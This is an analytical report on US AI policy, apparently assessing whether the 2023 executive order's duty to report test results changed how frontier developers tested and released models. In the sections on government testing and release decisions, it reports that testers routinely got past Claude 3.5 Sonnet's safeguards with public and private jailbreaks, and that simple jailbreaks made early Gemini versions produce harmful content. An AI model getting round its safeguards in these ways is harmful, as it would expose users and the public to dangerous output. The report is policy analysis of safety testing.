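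The scores from Wang and colleagues show which companies could document their promises by the end of 2024, but not whether those companies acted differently because of them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish progress reports, perhaps six months after making a commitment. Such reports would address that question directly, but nobody required them in 2023. Wang and colleagues also note that governments had adopted both voluntary and mandatory AI policies too recently for there to be much evidence on how well either works.

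## Government model testing under the 2024 voluntary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic earned their credit for information sharing by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute announced the agreements on August 29, 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company's memorandum of understanding would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

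*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that neither memorandum is legally binding. The announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release, and it does not define "major". A company that withheld a model might have received bad publicity, but would not have risked the fines and prison terms that backed the reporting duty.

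Unlike the reporting duty, the agreements let the government's own scientists test the model instead of reading the company's results. Emran Mian, a senior official in the UK's technology department, told members of Parliament that companies' own testing was not enough because they had commercial reasons to rush to market and would be "marking their own homework" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2024).

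The announcement did not mention training plans, computing clusters or the security of model weights, all of which the reporting duty covered. The Commerce Department listed the compulsory reports and the institute's testing separately among its achievements in October 2024. The two could have complemented each other, since BIS could learn about a model while a company was still planning it and the institute could examine it shortly before release.

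### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published results from two joint tests, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22 and one of OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarize the results. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards against misuse. Neither included self-replication as a subject, although the executive order did.

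Much of the testing treated the model as an agent that takes a series of actions on a computer. According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the testers' software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its earlier steps. The model proposed an action, the software carried it out in an isolated virtual environment, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first ran this process on practice tasks and fixed any prompts or settings that seemed to be limiting the model's performance.

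The table shows the main scores. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with o1-preview (an earlier release of o1), GPT-4o and the previous version of Sonnet. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
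| "Apprentice" cybersecurity challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the machine-learning test, 100 percent means the greatest improvement humans had achieved. The other figures are success rates. The technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives two figures for the apprentice challenges, 46 percent in its summary and 36 percent in its detailed results. The table uses 36 percent, which also appears in NIST's post.

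The institutes concluded that o1 performed largely on a par with existing models, except in cryptography. It solved 45 percent of the 40 public cybersecurity challenges, including every one that any comparison model solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them did. The US institute gave each model ten attempts at a challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The standard error on o1's score was 8 percentage points, so a different set of 40 challenges could easily have produced a smaller lead.

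Scores for the same models also changed between the two tests. The institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had tested for the Sonnet report. Among those four, the best score on general reasoning rose from 47 to 58 percent, while the best score on improving machine-learning models fell from 57 to 49 percent. The institutes had probably changed their tasks or software, or chance played a part, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

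For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without extra tools, both models did worse than human experts in every category tested except interpreting tables from research papers. With access to specialized biology software, Sonnet outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Both a vaccine researcher and someone making a biological weapon would need the skills these questions test. The UK institute's biology findings for both models were among the most sensitive results, and it did not publish them.

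In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of the model's cybersecurity attempts. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. A developer would struggle to assemble such a group by itself, which is one of the better arguments that government testing added to what companies already did.

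### How long the testers had

The institutes said they had access to both models for a "limited period" but did not give the number of days. If the US institute got access to Sonnet after announcing the agreement, it had the model for at most 54 days before Anthropic released it. The UK institute, which had tested Anthropic's previous model, could have started earlier.

The testers thought the short testing period affected their findings, and they expected users with more time to get better performance from both models and find more thorough ways around Sonnet's safeguards. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

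Testing before release gives officials a chance to warn the developer, but they may have to test an unfinished model. The early version of o1 that OpenAI provided had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the institutes had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and the UK institute said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

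### Whether the results changed either model

The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so the companies could have acted on them. There is no public evidence that either company changed its model or safeguards as a result.

The safeguard tests on Sonnet gave Anthropic the clearest reason to make a change. The US institute got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. The UK institute could routinely do the same using both public and private jailbreaks. NIST said these results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, which suggests that the weakness was common in the industry. The post, published four weeks after the release, does not show whether Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before release or decided that other protections were sufficient.

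Comparing the tested and released versions of o1 would not show whether the government's findings led OpenAI to change the model, either. The institutes tested a version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI already planned to add for the public release, so a difference between the versions could have come from those plans.

The companies' own documents add little. OpenAI (2024) noted in its o1 system card that both institutes had tested a version of the model, but did not include their results. In an addendum to its Claude 3 model card, Anthropic acknowledged the joint testing of Sonnet and a separate assessment by METR. Neither company attributed a change to the government's tests in these documents.

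The institutes also avoided any judgment that could have put formal pressure on a company. They warned in both technical reports that readers should not treat the results as an indication that a model is safe or appropriate to release. The companies received measurements and perhaps private advice, but still made the release decisions themselves.

### Disputes over early access in the UK

Government testing before release had begun in the UK, which had no equivalent of the US reporting duty. At the end of the Bletchley Park summit on November 2, 2023, the UK government announced a plan for testing models before and after deployment. According to the House of Commons committee, nine leading developers agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

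According to China Daily, the Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies wanted the UK institute to work faster. Unnamed sources close to the companies said that the institute's tests did not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a product. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed to let governments test models before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said testing was already under way.

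Politico reported in April that only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute early access, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, summarized the companies' replies in its newsletter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without giving the institute time to test it first. A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations. Sources at other developers worried that testing could leak trade secrets or slow down releases.

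It is uncertain whether any of these companies broke a promise. Commenters on the newsletter pointed out that nobody had published a detailed agreement, and one thought the companies had probably made a verbal commitment and then violated its spirit. The companies' replies fit that interpretation, because none denied having agreed to something.

In May, UK AISI gave a more positive account, saying it had tested one frontier model before its deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. The parliamentary committee was less satisfied and asked the government to identify the models the institute had tested, name any developer that had refused access, and disclose whether developers had made changes or declined to make them. Those answers would have been the most direct evidence available on whether government testing affected companies. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*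 (2026) records a minister still declining to give a "running commentary" on tested models in January 2026.

Access improved during 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic let the UK institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release, and that the institute shared its results with its US counterpart. By November, the UK institute had tested 16 models in its first year, some of them already public. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all taken part even though the institute had no statutory powers.

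The US reporting duty was in force both when Anthropic released Claude 3 without a UK test and when it submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one, so the duty does not explain the change very well. Press criticism, the Seoul summit or a more capable institute would all fit the timing better.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic signed

The executive order arguably made the US agreements possible. Without the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the order, the companies would have had no obvious federal partner. NIST also said in its announcement that the tests would build on the order and the July 2023 commitments.

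This is much stronger evidence that the order as a whole had influence than that the reporting duty did. NIST did not mention the duty in the announcement, and companies could sign without being covered by it. Companies that already had to send BIS their results might have felt they had less to lose by allowing direct testing, but neither company gave that as a reason. The UK had set up a testing institute without a reporting duty, so the US could presumably have done the same.

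OpenAI and Anthropic had both pledged outside testing in July 2023 and already had experience with it. OpenAI and DeepMind had also pledged in 2023 to share models with the UK government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. Anthropic's Jack Clark described the US agreement as building on the UK's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it appears to have extended something Anthropic was already doing.

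The August 2024 agreements still went further than the July 2023 pledges, which did not include giving a US agency access to unreleased models. Existing practice therefore does not fully explain why the companies signed the agreements.

For OpenAI, pressure from Congress may be part of the answer. On July 22, five senators wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, after reports of safety and employment problems at the company. They asked whether OpenAI would give US agencies its next foundation model for testing before deployment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). A footnote to that question linked to Politico's story about the UK institute, so the senators knew about the dispute in London.

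Around August 1, Altman announced that OpenAI had been working with the US institute on an early-access agreement. VentureBeat connected the announcement to the senators' concerns. Altman's wording implies that talks had already begun, perhaps before the senators' letter. The senators may have encouraged OpenAI to finish or publicize the agreement, but they probably did not prompt the talks.

California's SB 1047 was another source of pressure. In April 2024, the Center for AI Safety said the bill would require developers to certify that they had evaluated and reduced catastrophic risks before releasing a model, and would allow lawsuits against violators. Legislators weakened it on August 15, dropping a proposed state regulator among other changes, according to Tech Policy Press. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day.

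The institute announced its agreements on the day of the Senate vote. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) linked them to the growing push for regulation, and *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (Varghese, 2024) mentioned the approaching vote. A voluntary federal agreement could help companies argue that California did not need its own law.

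Altman came close to making that argument when he wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson interpreted as a dig at SB 1047. OpenAI had already written to California legislators with concerns about the bill, so it clearly had an interest in a federal alternative. This is good evidence that the bill affected how OpenAI presented the agreement, but weaker evidence that the bill led to the agreement, because the negotiations were public four weeks before the vote.

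Events after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29 also suggest that the bill does not fully explain the companies' cooperation. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet three weeks later and OpenAI released o1 in December, both after government testing. If the companies had wanted only to defeat the bill, they could have become less cooperative after the veto. But by then they had agreements to honor, and would have looked bad if they had abandoned them immediately.

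The evidence suggests that the order helped create an institution for the companies to work with, but that UK testing and political pressure better explain why they were willing to work with it that summer. The reporting duty itself seems to have contributed little.

### The developers that did not sign

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did not sign voluntary testing agreements with the US institute in 2024. In late October, the Commerce Department was still referring to only two developers. All four companies had joined the testing plan at Bletchley, and the reporting duty applied to developers above the thresholds whether or not they signed an agreement.

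If the reporting duty had been pushing companies toward government testing, we would expect more than two of the leading developers to have signed agreements. The duty could have influenced OpenAI and Anthropic more than the others, but there is no obvious reason why it would. xAI was probably training a model above the reporting threshold that autumn, so it had at least as much reason as either signer to think the duty covered it.

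Google accepted government testing without signing a US agreement. Google DeepMind was the only developer that Politico found to have given the UK institute early access by April 2024. It is based in London, which may have made the UK institute a more natural partner. Google and Meta did not sign US agreements, although both, like OpenAI, had written to California legislators with concerns about SB 1047, so opposition to the bill was not enough to make a company sign.

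Meta published the weights of its leading models, which makes its decision easier to understand. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B between October and November 2024, months after its release. They used standard tests of mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in different languages. NIST described the exercise as a way to learn how to run joint tests, and the institutes did not expect new findings about the model. Officials could run such tests at any time after a model's release, but if they found something dangerous, Meta could not recall every copy of the weights.

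## Release decisions while the duty was in force

Commerce could not have stopped Meta from publishing Llama 3.1, because section 4.2(a) entitled it to information but gave it no say over releases. If the reporting duty delayed, limited or cancelled any launch between October 2023 and January 2025, it must have done so indirectly.

### How a report could have affected a launch

Officials could have objected informally, for example by phoning a company that had told BIS about a worrying test result. The company would have had reasons to listen, since the same government buys AI services, sets export rules and proposes legislation. No law made safety a condition of release, but the administration talked as if it were one. Buchanan said in January 2024 that companies needed to "meet that bar", SecurityWeek reported.

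Officials would have needed to hear about a result before the launch to object in time, but BIS apparently had no routine way to collect updates after its January 2024 survey. CSET suggested that Congress could set up a dedicated office to receive and analyze the reports, which implies that the order had not clearly provided for one. The reports were confidential, so officials also could not pressure a company by threatening to publish its results.

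Reporting could also have led staff to test more. A safety team that wanted two more weeks of testing could have reminded executives that the company would have to describe its tests to the government. But the duty could have discouraged testing too, because the order covered only the results of tests a company had conducted. A cautious lawyer might have advised against running a test that could produce an embarrassing result.

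No filing was due before a launch, so lawyers could have waited until afterward to check what the company would report. If they did this work beforehand, it might have slowed the launch.

Extra testing is the easiest of these effects to look for, because companies describe their tests publicly and employees sometimes talk to reporters. The table compares GPT-4, which OpenAI released before the order, with four models launched while the duty was in force.

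| Launch | Known testing before release | Stated reason for the timing | Federal policy the company mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months of safety work | Safety, including concern about a race between developers | None; the pledges and order came later |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, February 2024 | Internal tests; outside groups had several weeks | Safety checks and further training | The order and the July 2023 commitments |
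| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About two months of outside red-teaming; one week for catastrophic-risk tests | No safety reason; leaders had set a May date | The July 2023 commitments |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Red-teaming; cyber, chemical and biological tests | None given | Work with NIST on common standards |
| Grok-2, August 2024 | Unclear | None documented | None documented |

### GPT-4 as a baseline

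OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, and had begun some safety tests on earlier versions. It retrained the model using testers' findings. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content.

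OpenAI took so long partly because it worried about starting a race in which developers would lower their safety standards. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect that risk, and they expected a further six-month delay to reduce it. OpenAI released the model anyway, describing the decision as a balance between limiting risk, allowing beneficial uses and learning from how people used it.

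OpenAI held back GPT-4 for more than half a year after training it, before the company had made any pledge to the White House. This makes it hard to credit the reporting duty with any delay of a few weeks in 2024, since companies were already willing to wait longer for their own reasons. However, later developers could reuse methods that OpenAI had to work out for GPT-4, so a shorter testing period in 2024 would not necessarily mean that a company was being less careful.

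### Gemini Ultra and the longest documented wait

Google announced its Gemini 1.0 models on December 6, 2023, five weeks after Biden signed the order. It put a version of the mid-sized model, Pro, into its Bard chatbot that day but held back the largest, Ultra. According to *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), the company was still completing safety checks on Ultra, including red-teaming by outsiders, and refining it with further training. It planned to give selected customers, developers and safety experts early access. Ultra came out in February 2024, according to a model guide from VIPS.

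Google's delay of Ultra is the clearest case of a company holding back a whole model in these months. Google announced the delay and its reasons seven weeks before BIS issued its survey on January 26, so the survey's timing is little evidence of a connection with the duty. Google also had a commercial reason to announce Ultra before it was ready, since it used the announcement to advertise test scores that beat GPT-4's. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in general terms about working with governments on AI risks and did not mention reporting to Commerce.

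Google did mention the order in its technical report on the models. *Gemini* (2023) says the company chose outside testers for their expertise in a range of areas, including those named in the White House commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley summit declaration. The testers had access to a December version of Ultra for "a number of weeks". They designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently of Google. They could not examine the model's weights, and Google wanted them to do most of their testing with the safety filters on, as ordinary users would.

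The order may therefore have affected which experts Google brought in before a major launch. The other companies' launch documents don't support a claim that strong. But Google named the order alongside two voluntary texts that cover many of the same subjects, and it had begun working with outside groups in 2023, possibly before the order. Google also cited the order as a guide to subjects worth testing, and a company could use it that way without having to report anything.

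The testing did lead Google to change the model. Its red team found that simple jailbreaks could make early versions produce responses promoting violence, self-harm and dangerous substances, and the company used the finding to reduce the problem in later versions. Developers ordinarily red-team models to find and fix such weaknesses, so we don't need the reporting duty to explain the change.

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

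OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, between three and four months after BIS issued its survey. That summer, The Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The story, which the Sun Journal republished, relied on three anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

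Testers completed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in a single week, despite complaints from employees. Outside red-teamers had been working on early versions of the model since March, so the company had not done all its safety testing in that week. But the rushed tests were the ones most closely related to the dangers listed in the executive order.

OpenAI disputed the criticism but confirmed the one-week period. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. In April, he had anticipated the problem and agreed on a fallback plan with executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team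 had already tested.

The team also held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders on risks, that there would be little time to analyze the results.

These preparations suggest that OpenAI took the tests seriously. Because of the fallback plan, a bad result could have changed which version the public received. But the plan also let the company launch something on time whatever the tests found, so testing had to fit the schedule.

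Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. She said it had tested the model extensively to comply with its White House commitments and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work. This is a documented case of a company limiting a launch for safety reasons while the duty was in force. The only federal policy Held credited was the voluntary pledge, but she was responding to a story about whether OpenAI had kept that pledge, so she had an obvious reason to mention it.

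White House spokeswoman Robyn Patterson also responded by referring to the pledges. She said that leading companies had made voluntary commitments on independent testing and transparency, which Biden expected them to meet. In the remarks the Post quoted, she did not mention that companies now had to report their test results to Commerce, although the story itself mentioned the executive order.

The GPT-4o launch is fairly strong evidence that the reporting duty did not make OpenAI's leaders much more cautious about release dates. BIS had already sent its survey, employees were asking for more time, and the tests covered subjects of interest to the government. If the prospect of federal scrutiny had much influence inside the company, we would expect it to have helped those employees get more time.

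The rushed testing is weaker evidence that the duty had no effect at all. The employees who complained expected the model to pass, and OpenAI might have spent longer testing a more dangerous one. We also can't rule out that OpenAI would have allowed even less time without the duty.

### Llama 3.1 and a release that Meta could not reverse

On July 23, 2024, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download. It could not recall them afterward, so officials who wanted to use the reports to influence a launch would have had the most reason to do so here, and they would have had to act before the release.

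Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) describes the tests the company ran before release. Meta examined whether the model would help attackers with low or moderate skills use chemical and biological weapons more than the internet would. Outside experts helped with these tests, which covered several stages of planning an attack. Meta also assessed cyberattack risks, including targeted phishing emails and autonomous hacking. It found no meaningful increase in attackers' abilities in either area.

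Meta did not say how long this work took or why it chose July. It argued that openly available models benefit developers and the world, and that they would make AI safer overall. It mentioned government efforts to define AI safety and its own work with NIST on common definitions and evaluations, but not the duty to report test results to Commerce. Meta had a reason to mention any such reports, because they might have reassured readers worried about an irreversible release.

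The weapons tests resemble what companies had to report under section 4.2(a), so the order may have encouraged them. However, Meta described the kinds of threat it tested as consistent with research on other leading models, which suggests that it was following other developers. It also went ahead with the launch without a specific test for self-replication. Nothing about the launch suggests that the duty made Meta more hesitant to publish weights.

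### Grok-2

xAI, which had not signed the July 2023 commitments, released Grok-2 in August 2024. Goldman (2024), writing in Fortune, attributed the chatbot's appeal as "fun" to a deliberate lack of substantial guardrails. xAI had made its Grok-1 models open source, but TechTarget reported that it released no code, weights or technical details that would let users compare Grok-2 with other models. We therefore know very little about how xAI tested it.

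The weak guardrails in xAI's chatbot suggest that the company was not trying to look cautious to federal officials, though it could still have privately run tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

xAI was already under public pressure from state governments. On August 5, five states sent Elon Musk an open letter asking him to fix Grok after it spread false information about ballot deadlines and Vice President Kamala Harris, according to TechTarget. The letter concerned the existing chatbot, and xAI released Grok-2 later that month. Government officials can clearly press a company about a model without any power to approve it, but these officials learned of the problem from what the chatbot told the public and did not need a confidential report.

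### How much the lack of a traced case means

There is no public evidence that the reporting duty delayed, limited, changed or cancelled any launch between October 2023 and January 2025. Google and OpenAI gave other reasons for what they held back, and the government tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 took place under voluntary agreements.

The duty had few opportunities to affect a launch, however. Gemini Ultra, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Grok-2 were all probably below the computing threshold, so their developers could have argued that the duty did not apply. Grok 3 was above the threshold but came out after the duty had ended. A rule aimed at larger models might have had more influence if it had lasted until companies were ready to release them.

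Officials could also have informally persuaded a developer to add a filter or run one more test without outsiders finding out. They had to keep the reports confidential, and the company would have had little reason to announce that the government had persuaded it to change its plans.

A long delay would have been harder to hide, because many employees work toward a launch and some talk to reporters. The public learned about GPT-4o's one-week test within months. If a federal objection had held up a major model, someone would probably have said so by now, especially since critics of the order were looking for examples of regulation slowing American companies.

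Later reporting suggests that the Biden administration never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request by the US government. The story appeared the day after OpenAI's chief executive discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary. Axios could not have known about every private conversation in 2024, but a similar request under Biden would probably have become public in the two years since.

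The 2026 request also shows that officials can influence a launch informally, without a reporting duty like the one in Biden's order. According to Axios, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release, and the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities. Officials intervened because they thought the model was unusually powerful. Officials in 2024 may never have had a comparable reason to object, even if they read every report carefully.

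BIS may have better evidence in its files, since the January 2024 survey apparently covered pauses in development or deployment. But BIS may never have asked about later delays.

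## Developer practice after the duty ended in January 2025

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that companies no longer had to send the government their safety test results after Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. If the reporting duty had been sustaining any practices, some of them should have weakened after it ended.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked in the Biden White House's science office, told IAPP that the technology industry had argued it could adopt many AI governance principles voluntarily. He said the country was now in a "live experiment" on whether that was true. He expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes.

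### What each finding predicts

The three possible findings lead us to expect different things after January 2025.

| Possible finding | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The duty changed practice | Companies drop tests or safeguards they had added because of it | Those tests and safeguards continue |
| It codified existing practice | No break in January 2025 | A sharp fall soon afterward in the subjects companies had to report on |
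| It kept practice from slipping | Standards fall, including some that predate the order | Similar lapses while the duty was in force |

These predictions partly overlap. A company that built a biological-weapons test because of the duty could keep running it cheaply, so a lasting effect of the duty might look the same as codification. A fall in standards could also have another cause. It would point more clearly to the duty if standards fell more for dangerous-capability tests and weight security than for other subjects, and more at companies near the computing threshold than at smaller ones.

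Section 4.2(a) also never required a public report. A missing system card is therefore mainly evidence about the July 2023 commitments, which did.

### Late and missing safety reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising it as the best model on common benchmarks. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, the July 2023 commitments almost certainly covered the model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

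Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the model's launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available, and a longer report appeared in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's reply that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. In April, Google had not answered questions about government testing. If its reply is accurate, the testing went ahead and only the publication was delayed.

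OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It argued that the model was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that a spokesperson also cited the company's 2023 statement on AI governance, which prioritized safety testing only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

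In the July 2023 commitments, companies pledged to publish reports on new models more powerful than the industry frontier. If the frontier means the best models of July 2023, the pledge probably covered GPT-4.1. OpenAI measured a 21.4-point gain on a software test over GPT-4o, which was itself released after July 2023, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. OpenAI seems to have assumed that the frontier moves with each new model. On that reading, a company can release a model much stronger than GPT-4 without publishing a report, as long as a better model already exists.

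Outsiders supplied some of the missing safety information. SplxAI, a red-teaming company, gave GPT-4.1 the same safety instructions it had used for GPT-4o and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. Some of that difference came from the instructions. OpenAI had said the new model needed more explicit ones, and SplxAI got better results after spending four or five hours rewriting them. eWeek reported that OpenAI opened a public web page for safety evaluation results after the criticism.

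xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and did not respond to questions about whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks worked for a competitor, but his complaint that nobody outside could tell which tests xAI had run was accurate.

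| Model | Launch | Public safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | None documented |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six pages on April 16; longer report in late June | Tested before release; report "forthcoming" |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None at launch | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at launch | No reply; an adviser said xAI had run tests |

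Three of these lapses came within about three months of the revocation, as we would expect if the duty had prevented such lapses. But OpenAI had published GPT-4o's system card about three months after the model's launch in 2024, while the duty was in force. That delay was much longer than Google's. xAI had also released earlier Grok models without public safety results, so it was following its usual practice with Grok 4.

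Grok 4 is the best example of what the government lost. Grok 3 was already well above the computing threshold, so Grok 4 very likely was too. Under section 4.2(a), BIS could have demanded the test results that Hendrycks said existed. After January 2025, xAI could withhold them from officials as well as the public.

### Testing time at OpenAI

The Financial Times reported on April 11, 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less" (excerpted in City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI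 push*). When asked about the report, OpenAI referred to its updated safety policy.

This evidence is more relevant to the duty than a late system card because it concerns the tests themselves. It is also hard to dismiss, since eight sources broadly agree. But GPT-4o's one-week test took place eight months before the revocation. The duty did not guarantee longer tests even while it was in force, so its removal is a poor explanation for short ones.

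OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the same month. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to address those harms by investigating influence campaigns and tightening its licensing terms, rather than by testing models for them before release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, thought it had also backed away from a commitment to test fine-tuned models. He preferred that to leaving the commitment in place and not following it, but wanted OpenAI to be clearer about the change.

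The executive order's four test subjects included self-replication but not persuasion. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini names the three categories that the company now tracks under its new policy: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The list no longer includes model autonomy, the 2023 category closest to self-replication.

Three months after the order ended, OpenAI downgraded self-replication, one of the order's subjects. We would expect this if the duty had been preventing a decline, but it is modest evidence at most. OpenAI may still test for self-replication as part of its work on self-improvement, and it removed persuasion at the same time, which the end of the duty cannot explain.

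### What companies kept doing

None of the signers appears to have publicly withdrawn from the July 2023 commitments. OpenAI relied on the commitments' wording to defend GPT-4.1, and Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments. The companies argued about what their promises covered, which suggests they still saw some disadvantage in openly abandoning them.

Developers also continued to publish safety policies and reports. Five companies, including Meta and xAI, released their first policies in the month after the revocation. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card but published one for o3 and o4-mini, so it was still reporting on its most capable models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for many models, including minor ones, dated as late as August 2026. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated November 18, 2025, the day Google launched the model.

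These examples are better evidence that the duty codified existing practice than that developers' practice depended on it. They provide less evidence about quality. Meta's card for Llama 4 drew complaints about its brevity, and average transparency scores fell in 2025, although changes in the scoring explain much of the drop.

### Government testing without the reporting duty

Companies largely did not resist the American safety institute, at least through mid-2026, despite Venkatasubramanian's worry that they would resist such institutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" but the center would still ensure that AI systems were secure, MeriTalk reported. CAISI kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, according to Axios'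 *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, three of the companies that had not signed in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before and after release, some in classified settings. Developers often supplied model versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing.

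By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST does not break these down by year or developer, but the institute had published only a few before the revocation, so most probably came later.

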